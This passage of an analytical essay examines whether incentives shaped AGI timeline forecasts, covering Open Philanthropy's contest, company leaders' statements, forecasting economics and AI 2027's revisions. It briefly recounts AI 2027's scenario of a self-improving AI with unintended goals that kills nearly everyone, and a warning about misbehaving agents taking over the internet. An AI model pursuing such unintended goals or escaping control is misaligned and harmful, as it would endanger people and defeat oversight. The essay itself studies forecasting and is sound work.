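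The former researcher once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person refused to answer so that grantees wouldn't adjust their opinions to match. So at least some staff knew about the problem that Yudkowsky said they had missed. But this precaution did little on AGI dates, because anyone could read Cotra's report.

The former researcher accepted that grantees may have conformed anyway. He thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy mostly because of its reputation for careful thinking, and less because of its money. He added that Yudkowsky's readers defer to Yudkowsky for the same reason, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer. Clarke's survey supports his view of how much people defer, but it didn't cover why so many people chose Cotra.

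### The contest for critics

Yudkowsky's most checkable example was a prize contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for essays that might change its staff's minds about the probability of AGI by January 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Two thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs. The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't write to please them. Yudkowsky said anyone could have predicted that all the money would go to people arguing for later dates and lower risk.

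The list of winners supports his claim. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported six winners from 135 entries. The two $50,000 prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets don't expect AGI in the next 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who criticised an argument that uses evolution to predict disaster. David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won smaller prizes for essays that gave reasons to think catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, calling the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

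Only the essay on markets was about dates, so the contest is better evidence of the funder's attitude to risk than of its views on timing. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, explained in the comments that the judges wanted the best challenges to their worldview, so it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of the risks than the judges were. But an argument that AGI would come sooner than the judges thought would have challenged them too. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so there was plenty of room to raise them.

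One entry, by Marius Hobbhahn, argued exactly that. Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set out disagreements with Cotra's model that led to shorter timelines. He thought that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed and that her model understated the uncertainty, and he has turned out to be right about the algorithms. He did not win a prize. Perhaps the judges already knew these objections, since Cotra had shortened her own date the year before. Her updated probability of transformative AI by 2043 was a little over 50%, higher than any judge's figure for AGI. The two milestones differ, and the judges included staff who worked on global health, but Open Philanthropy does seem to have been slower to revise its view than Cotra, whose estimate it relied on.

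Prizes can also influence people who didn't enter. One commenter worried that the funder's prestige would lead readers to trust the winning essays, even though Schukraft had warned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in them.

Yudkowsky extended his accusation to the superforecasters. He said a funder can hire people who advertise themselves as superforecasters and be told there is a 1% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. Someone replied that superforecasters had put the chance at 5% or more in the 2022 tournament, which Yudkowsky presumably meant. They were also much further off than the funder on other questions. In 2020 Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.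 If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have forecast faster progress.

Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed which kind of disagreement was welcome, but he had no evidence for this. The order of events makes it less likely, because the funder hadn't paid for the tournament and recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research only after the tournament had ended.

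### How Cotra's date moved

| When | Milestone | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| February 2026 | AI that beats the best human experts at all work done remotely on a computer | Probably in the early 2030s |

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median ten years earlier for three main reasons. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought it more likely that developers could train such AI on short tasks, and progress had been surprisingly fast. She published the update about four months before ChatGPT's release, while working for Open Philanthropy. It is the best counterexample to Yudkowsky's picture of an organisation stuck at an estimate of 30 years, although she was speaking for herself.

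The 2026 date, which she gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast, is for a less demanding milestone, because AI could outperform every expert at desk work before it made the economy grow by 20% a year. She was still more cautious than many people in business. On a panel in New York, seven or eight people had raised their hands when the moderator asked whether AI able to do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030, but she hadn't. In March, after moving to METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering from that January already felt much too conservative.

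Each of these changes went in the same direction, which invites suspicion, although most forecasters had the same surprises in these years.

### Why the 2050 estimate was late

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She forecast spending and the price of computing fairly well, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure has been about 3. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power (the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected.

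The estimated date depends heavily on yearly growth. One of Cotra's middle guesses was that transformative AI would need 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 300 billion times as many as GPT-3. The industry would reach that level in about 21 years, around 2041, if growth were 3.6-fold a year, and in about 11 years, around 2031, if it were 10.7-fold. Cotra's full model gave a later date than 2041 partly because it included guesses that required more computation and limits on how much the world could spend. The guesses that critics mocked most, such as the one based on evolution, barely affected the result because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

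If a motive influenced the estimate, it most likely did so through the forecast for algorithms, because Cotra had to use her judgement there. Her main source, a paper on image recognition, had found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can't practise directly on a transformative task as they can on a benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, which suits compound growth, this adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between yearly gains of 1.3-fold and 3-fold. The rest came from the paper, which had measured progress on an easy problem.

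Cotra also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and that some readers would reasonably adjust the figure the other way. She would have been unlikely to point out the weakest part of her estimate if she were protecting a convenient date.

The algorithm figure is only part of the explanation. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 post lists about five changes that moved her date earlier, and that none of them simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. The model therefore had many assumptions that a modeller could set to give an earlier or later date, and in 2020 Cotra seems to have chosen values that gave a later date for several of them. She recalled that at the time she would have given meaningfully different probabilities on different days.

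Kokotajlo's experience shows how flexible Cotra's model was. He changed each input in the spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky argued that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and people then look for inputs that match it. Kokotajlo accepted that people tend to do this, but thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

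Open Philanthropy had no obvious incentive to favour a late date. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his main technical advisers on AI were close friends, and warned of the risks of relying too heavily on them. They included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. If the advisers MacAskill remembers were among these friends, friendship would have pushed Open Philanthropy's estimate towards early dates. Karnofsky has since disclosed that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic and a holding in OpenAI. Those holdings would also gain from a belief in early AGI, and he doesn't claim that his views are unaffected.

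The wish to seem respectable is a more plausible pressure than money. A funder trying to interest academics in AI risk had reason to prefer a careful model and a date they would take seriously. This could explain a habit of choosing cautious values, even if nobody intended a particular result. But most of the measurable error came from a paper that turned out to be a poor guide, so ordinary error probably explains more of why the estimate was too late than caution does.

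AGI hasn't arrived, so, as titotal pointed out, it is undecided whether 2050 was a worse forecast than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky has never published a formal date, but one commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from two half-joking statements. One was a bet with Bryan Caplan, and the other was a remark in December 2022 that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's date would prove better than Cotra's if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy came before 2037, and put the chance of that at about 55%. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had only told Cotra, when pressed for a direction, that her dates were too late. He was right about the direction, but he had expected a new kind of AI to overtake the existing methods. According to Alexander,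 progress has so far come mostly from scaling those methods up.

Cotra has since written that she now defers heavily on AGI dates to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because they understand the arguments as well as she does and have far more experience working with the latest AI. The funder's best-known forecaster therefore took her dates partly from a grantee, Redwood, whereas Yudkowsky had worried that grantees would take theirs from the funder.

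## Dates given by heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies are accused of announcing early dates because early dates bring in money, the opposite of Yudkowsky's accusation that a funder settled on a comfortably late date. The dates they give mostly don't depend on whether they are speaking to investors, staff, governments or the general public. When one leader's dates differ, the statements usually come from different years. What they tell different audiences differs most sharply on how dangerous AI is.

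### The dates by audience

Many of the public dates below come from Gizmodo's late-2025 article *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The others come mainly from Anthropic's policy papers, Amodei's essays and Hassabis's remarks in Tom's Guide.

| Audience | When | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Late 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and than everyone combined by 2030 |
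| Public | January 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 |
| Public | Early 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI probably before Trump's term ends in January 2029 |
| Public | March 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI in five to ten years |
| Public | Mid-2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence "in sight" |
| Public | October 2025 | Altman | A target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
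| Public | January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI could be two years away |
| Public | October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI could arrive within two to three years |
| Governments | March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Governments | June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI likely if current trends last another year or two |
| Staff | July 2026 | Zuckerberg | AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected |
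| Investors | October 2026 | Anthropic | Models might develop faster than the company can make them safe |

These milestones differ. Anthropic (2025) told the US government that "powerful AI" would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at everything. An automated researcher might be good only at AI research.

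A target is also different from a forecast. When Altman announced the March 2028 goal, he added that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it. A company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because the target helps it decide what to buy and whom to hire.

### Differences of time and of audience

Showing that a date depends on the audience requires two statements made at about the same time to different people. Anthropic made such a pair in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI policy. Anthropic wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in a summary for the public it wrote that it expected this "in late 2026 or early 2027". "As soon as" marks the early edge of a range, while "expect" suggests its middle. Many readers saw only the firmer version, since Transformer's *What AI companies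 want from Trump* quoted it when describing the submission.

If Anthropic had wanted to frighten the government into acting, it should have saved its firmer wording for the government. But the submission also contains a flat prediction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. All three sentences are consistent with a 10% chance by the end of 2026, 50% by spring 2027 and 95% by January 2029. That forecast is very confident, and the Redwood researcher gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance.

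The summary by Amodei's company credits the date to his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which says that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. The summary leaves out the second possibility. This need not have been strategic, because people who shorten a text tend to cut the qualifications first.

Anthropic had something to gain from urgency. It asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports, which would slow its Chinese competitors. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and for federal agencies to use AI wherever their staff process text, images, audio or video. The new power would lower Anthropic's costs, and the federal use would increase its sales. But it also said the government should require companies like itself to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security,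 which would cost it money.

Amodei's dates have moved later. In January 2025 he told an audience at Davos that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. A year later, Semafor reported, he wrote that it could be two years away, which means about the start of 2028. In June 2026 he told policymakers in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws (the observed link between more computing power and better AI) held for "only a year or two longer". That gives a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The audiences differed, but the dates moved later as time passed, by perhaps six months to a year over seventeen months. His wording also changed from "will" to "could" and "if".

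Hassabis instead moved his date earlier. In March 2025 he told reporters in London that AGI was five to ten years off, and by October 2026 he said it could arrive within two to three. Both men run companies that gain from early dates, yet their dates moved in opposite directions and now nearly coincide at around 2028. A shared wish to attract money doesn't explain this well. Two people learning from the same results might well converge like this, although they might also be copying each other.

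Zuckerberg's two statements don't establish that he told the public one thing and staff another, although they look like the best example of this. He made them a year apart, and someone who expected superintelligence soon in 2025 could have been disappointed by agents since then. The statements also concern different things, since superintelligence can be "in sight" while this year's agents lag behind a plan. To show that he told the two audiences different things, he would have had to tell the public in July 2026 that agents were on schedule. Heads of large companies also know that reporters often learn what they tell staff.

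### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's statements in the autumn of 2026 differ more by audience. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In October the company filed its share prospectus with the US regulator.

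Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries a great deal about AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. He found that the company's core business plan was to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it told investors its rivals would otherwise beat it.

The public therefore read in September that the process might be too dangerous to pursue, and investors read in October that the business depended on it. Someone can believe both if he wants a limit on everyone and intends to race as long as there isn't one. But either document alone would mislead a reader about the company's plans.

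Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One risk is that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to safeguard them. The company also acknowledged "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks at length partly because shareholders can sue over dangers that a company concealed.

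The law also discourages early dates in a prospectus. US law protects companies from many lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A firm date for AGI is therefore a greater legal risk in a prospectus than in an essay or at Davos. The simple hype account is wrong about the formal sale of shares, where an exaggerated date could cost a company most. Companies can also excite investors without giving a date. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies who has analyzed their leaders' manifestos for years, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

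### Why people who agree announce different dates

Economists have studied a similar problem among professional forecasters of economic growth, whose employers want publicity as well as accuracy. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked what forecasters would announce if they all had the same information and agreed on the probabilities. In their model, a forecaster who announces the value *x* expects to earn

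*w* − *s*(*μ* − *x*)² + *bP* · *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

Here *w* is her base pay and *μ* is the average outcome that everyone expects. The probability of *x* is *f*(*x*), and *n*(*x*) is the number of people who announce it. *P* is the value of the publicity for being right, shared among everyone who named the right value. The weights *s* and *b* measure how much her employer cares about accuracy and publicity. If only accuracy matters, everyone announces *μ*, and if only publicity matters, announcements spread out until *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*) is the same for every value.

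Suppose 100 forecasters agree that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, a 30% chance from 2030 to 2035 and a 60% chance later. Those who name the right period will share a prize of $100,000. If all 100 name the most likely period, each expects $600 (60% of $100,000, divided by 100). The first person to switch to "before 2030" would be alone in naming that period and expect $10,000. So people switch until 10 name the earliest period, 30 the middle one and 60 the last. Each then expects $1,000, and an eleventh person who joined the earliest group would expect $909.

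Ten people now announce that AGI will arrive before 2030, although they hold the same view as the sixty who announce a date after 2035. A journalist who interviews one person from each group will report a deep disagreement that doesn't exist. If employers also care about accuracy, fewer people choose extreme dates, but some still do.

Laster and colleagues checked the model against 1,197 forecasts of US growth made between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from being in the news, strayed furthest from the average forecast, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it. The average was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long records, so those who strayed from it gave up accuracy. The study can't rule out overconfidence as another explanation for why they strayed.

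The model can explain bold late dates as well as bold early ones. According to Gizmodo, Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis". Disagreeing with his peers got him into the news, and he also sells business software that very capable AI might replace.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes a pressure in the opposite direction. Suppose the public expects AGI in 2044, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 2028. If she thinks the two are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 2036, halfway between them. In a contest that rewards only the most accurate person, she gains by relying more on her private evidence, and might say 2032, because fewer rivals will be near her if she turns out to be right.

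Now suppose there is no contest and she only wants to look well informed. People will eventually compare her forecast with what happened and judge how good her evidence was. Her best guess is 2036, so she wants people to think her private evidence pointed to 2036. Someone with that evidence would honestly announce 2040, halfway between 2036 and 2044, so she announces 2040. But this works only if the audience expects honesty. Once people know that forecasters do this, they stop taking the figures at face value, and in the model forecasters then give less precise forecasts instead of later ones. One would expect people in that position to use phrases such as "in sight", although executives normally talk that way too.

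Neither model fits company heads closely. Laster and colleagues found no clear sign that forecasters leaned towards outcomes that suited their employers, but most of those employers had no great stake in whether growth would be 2% or 3%. They cite an earlier study that did find such a bias in exchange-rate forecasts, where importers and exporters have opposite interests. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out "partisan" forecasters, who profit when other people invest because of a forecast, a group that clearly includes heads of AI companies.

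Suppose investors in the example also pay $1,000 to anyone who names the period before 2030, whether or not AGI arrives by then. That is as much as each person previously expected from the prize. People now move into the earliest group until it has about 32 members instead of 10, and each of the 100 expects about $1,316. Their beliefs have not changed, but the average of their announcements, which was a good guide when only publicity mattered, is now too early.

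Nearly all the company heads in the table named dates in the early part of the range. If they had chosen dates only for publicity, the dates would have been more spread out. So either they believe AGI will arrive early, perhaps because the people who start AI companies are the ones who believe this, or they gain something besides publicity by saying so.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made the arrival of AGI worth a great deal of money. When Microsoft invested in 2019, the two companies agreed that its rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had also defined AGI financially, as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit.

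OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI came early, and Microsoft if it came late. Their chief executives' public statements were consistent with those interests. In early 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. In February 2025, on Patel's podcast, Microsoft's Satya Nadella called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10%.

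Only a declaration of AGI could trigger the clause ending Microsoft's rights, but an early forecast could still have strengthened OpenAI's position when the two companies renegotiated. If AGI was close, Microsoft's rights would soon lapse and were therefore worth less.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, though its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end by 2030, or sooner if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The new terms left OpenAI with much less to gain from declaring AGI early.

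The clause probably wasn't the main influence on the dates company heads gave. Altman announced the March 2028 target on the same day as the new terms, when he would have had less reason to give early dates if the clause had been behind them. That is a single statement, and he still had other investors to please. But Amodei and Musk, whose companies had no such clause, had given even earlier dates than he had.

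### Officials who said the warnings were wrong

Some people have used late dates to calm the public. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. He said doomers had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models had ended up with similar scores. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said events had effectively disproved the idea that AGI was imminent.

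Sacks had a point about runaway leads, but similar scores are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because several companies can be level with one another and all be close to it. Krishnan's claim was premature, because the earliest date Anthropic had given the government was more than a year away.

The administration had its own reasons to prefer a late date. It opposed heavy regulation of AI and wanted to sell American chips abroad. In March 2025 Anthropic asked it to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The government restricted the chip in April and let sales resume in July, shortly before its advisers spoke. If AGI were a year or two away, those sales would be much harder to justify. A late date was therefore convenient, but this doesn't show that the officials chose it for that reason.

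By 2026, reassurances about AI no longer depended on when AGI would arrive. A person can expect enormously powerful AI soon and still dismiss the danger. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay, but he also said "Whoever wins AI, wins".

Journalists can also reassure readers unintentionally. Gizmodo reported that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline only a 23% chance, but that figure was LEAP's forecast of votes, not the probability that the timeline is right.

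### Calls to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked for limits on his own company's product, which would be odd if company heads gave early dates only to raise money. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, although Musk's endorsement was only three words long. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

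Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A columnist for The New Indian Express replied by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and benefit from it. On this view, the leaders want a slowdown because it would benefit them.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and everyone slows to half speed, the rival needs twelve months to match what the leader has today. The leader can sell its best model for twice as long before anyone catches up, and every company spends less on training in the meantime. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

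The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could easily afford the new rules. It also questions how independent the outside evaluators would be, since Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as one of them for $1 billion over five years. Chinese state media read the proposal as an attempt to protect America's lead, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

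A promise to slow down is also easy to make if nobody can check whether it is kept. The New Indian Express columnist compares it with missile control, which worked because satellites could count the missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei proposed and Anthropic has begun to admit, are meant to solve this problem. Amodei modelled them on bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

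A company that slows down alone gets none of the benefits of a joint slowdown. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic had a six-month lead, it would lose nearly a quarter of it. Nothing in the capture theory or the prospectus suggested this would happen, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that Anthropic wouldn't pace itself alone. But the only evidence for the delay is Amodei's word, and a company could delay training for other reasons and say it did so for safety. He announced the delay about eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the announcement can't have affected the price Anthropic got for them.

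Karpf also complains that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The complaint has some force, because the IPO helped pay for computing power, which made it easier to keep up the pace that Amodei says is too fast. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand but had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Amodei answers that safe practices spread more easily from a company that is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

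An executive may sincerely expect powerful AI by 2028 and still favour the rules that hurt his company least, so a self-serving proposal does not show that the date is insincere. A call to slow down depends on an early date as much as a request for investment does, since nobody needs to slow a technology that is forty years away.

Company heads, unlike other forecasters, can also change the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model assumes that forecasters can't. If Amodei gets the slowdown he wants, powerful AI will arrive later than he predicted, and a missed date will no longer be evidence that he exaggerated.

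## AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Most company heads give dates for AGI that are too vague to be clearly proved wrong, but in April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put a year in the title of their scenario, *AI 2027*. They have since moved their dates both earlier and later, and they keep a public record of the changes. If staking a reputation on a date makes people reluctant to change it, the effect should appear in that record.

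### The scenario and the dates behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of the next few years. During 2026 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 its AI comes close to automating programming completely, and China steals the model. The AI then improves itself until, by December, it far surpasses people at everything and has goals its makers did not intend. In one ending the United States and China keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

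Kokotajlo's co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. They called the scenario their best guess, not a recommendation, and said their goal was accuracy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were.

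AI 2027 got its year from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, although the whole team still saw 2027 as the most likely single year or close to it. Lifland told the podcast that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they kept 2027.

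The team also wrote the scenario's forecasting model fairly late, and Lifland described it as mostly an explanation of their reasoning. Two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could take over the work of a company's best programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had missed something. The published research did support the scenario's date, but the team had chosen that date before writing the research.

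So the date was already hard to change before anyone outside the team had reason to hold the authors to it. Any forecast written as a long, detailed story has this problem, whether or not its authors care about their reputations.

### How the year got into the title

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He thought it had held up well, but it stopped before the story ended, and he saw the new scenario as the promised conclusion. When the team surveyed its members about a name, he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. Discussions had also convinced him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. He now thinks that, of his three choices, only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Until he checked the survey, he remembered having argued for that one as his preferred title.

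Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the title "AI 2027" in December 2025, during the online argument about Open Philanthropy's 2050 estimate. He said he had shaken his head at it for "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the authors had taken a short-term gain at the expense of people who were behaving more cooperatively. He hadn't complained earlier because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect.

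Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake. Someone who had influenced the project argued that people who believe in a very early date should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and correct them if they turn out to be wrong. Others in the discussion thought no other title would have attracted as much attention.

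One participant thought the title hardly mattered. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody considers it an ordinary technology, no one will hold the year against the authors. If it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This argument leaves out the case that should worry Yudkowsky most, in which AI still looks fairly ordinary to most people at the end of 2027 and AGI arrives two or three years later. People would then be least likely to take the authors' warnings seriously in the years just before AGI, when they most needed to hear them.

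### Whether Kokotajlo believed the date

A few months after publication, a critic asked whether the authors had honestly thought AGI was so close, or had picked a near date to frighten readers. The critic worried that false alarms would exhaust people and look like crying wolf. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then he put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%. He added that the team had finished its draft in December 2024 and spent the following months editing, and that they had noted in a footnote on the front page that their medians were somewhat later than 2027.

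His earlier statements support him. In November 2023, when he had no scenario to promote, he gave 2027 as his median for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did remotely, and in January 2025 he still gave 2027 for AGI. He also told the critic that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his dates move later again after several years of only moving closer. Someone who wanted AGI to be near would be unlikely to say this, although the remark is weak evidence because it is easy to make.

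Another participant suggested that the authors might have given 2027 only about a 10% chance and thought that this was far more than most people realised. The critic replied that most people can't use a figure like 10%, that they treat it as either "won't happen" or "certain to happen", and that a vivid story pushes them towards the second. Kokotajlo's answer rules out the 10% suggestion for him. It is closer to the truth for Lifland, who thought in April 2025 that AGI was more likely to come after 2030 than before it. The title "AI 2027" fitted Kokotajlo's beliefs much better than Lifland's.

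### Eight years of medians

The table gives both men's medians for AGI, mostly from the AI Futures Project's log of its past forecasts. For April 2026 the project reported that its medians had shifted earlier by about a year and a half, so the last row is January's figures minus that amount.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
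| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040 but no median. Lifland, who compiled the log, guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. The 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

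The fastest change in Kokotajlo's median, from 2050 to 2030, took less than a year. GPT-3 came out during that time, but the log doesn't include a reason for the change. In 2022, the year he joined OpenAI and the company released ChatGPT, his median fell again, from 2029 to 2027. He already expected AGI early when he took the job, but this two-year drop might have come from his new colleagues or from what he saw inside the company.

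The two men's AGI forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland's moved earlier. Before the project began, he had already brought his forecast forward by 22 years, and he attributes much of this change to AI progress that surprised him. In 2022, for example, he admitted that he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

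In mid-2024 he moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes partly to the people around him. He had been working with Kokotajlo for months, and Larsen joined them at about that time. By his account, social influence explains at most three of the 29 years. But he also says he has forgotten the exact reasons, and people notice the influence of an argument more easily than that of their social surroundings. He attributes his next move, to 2032, to early results from the team's model and to AI scoring better than expected on a set of machine-learning research tasks. This evidence was only partly independent of his colleagues, since the team had built the model.

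Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, also influenced Kokotajlo. When he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he gave their argument as his main reason. They estimated when AI would master the existing tests of research engineering, and then how long it would take to close the gap between those tests and real work. Kokotajlo suspected that the argument had convinced him only because events such as the slowing gains from training models on ever more text had already changed his intuitions.

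In August 2026 a reader pointed out that the two men's forecasts still hadn't converged, although Kokotajlo's median was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland found this "somewhat concerning", and a colleague agreed that the team should discuss it more. Another reader hoped they wouldn't, preferring forecasters who felt no pressure to agree. Within three months the whole team expected the same milestone in 2027. Some of them had wanted to agree before new evidence arrived, though that evidence is the obvious reason for the change.

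### The press in January 2026

When the project published a new model at the end of 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in an article still available as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article contrasted the scenario's date for fully autonomous coding, 2027, with a new forecast of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence.

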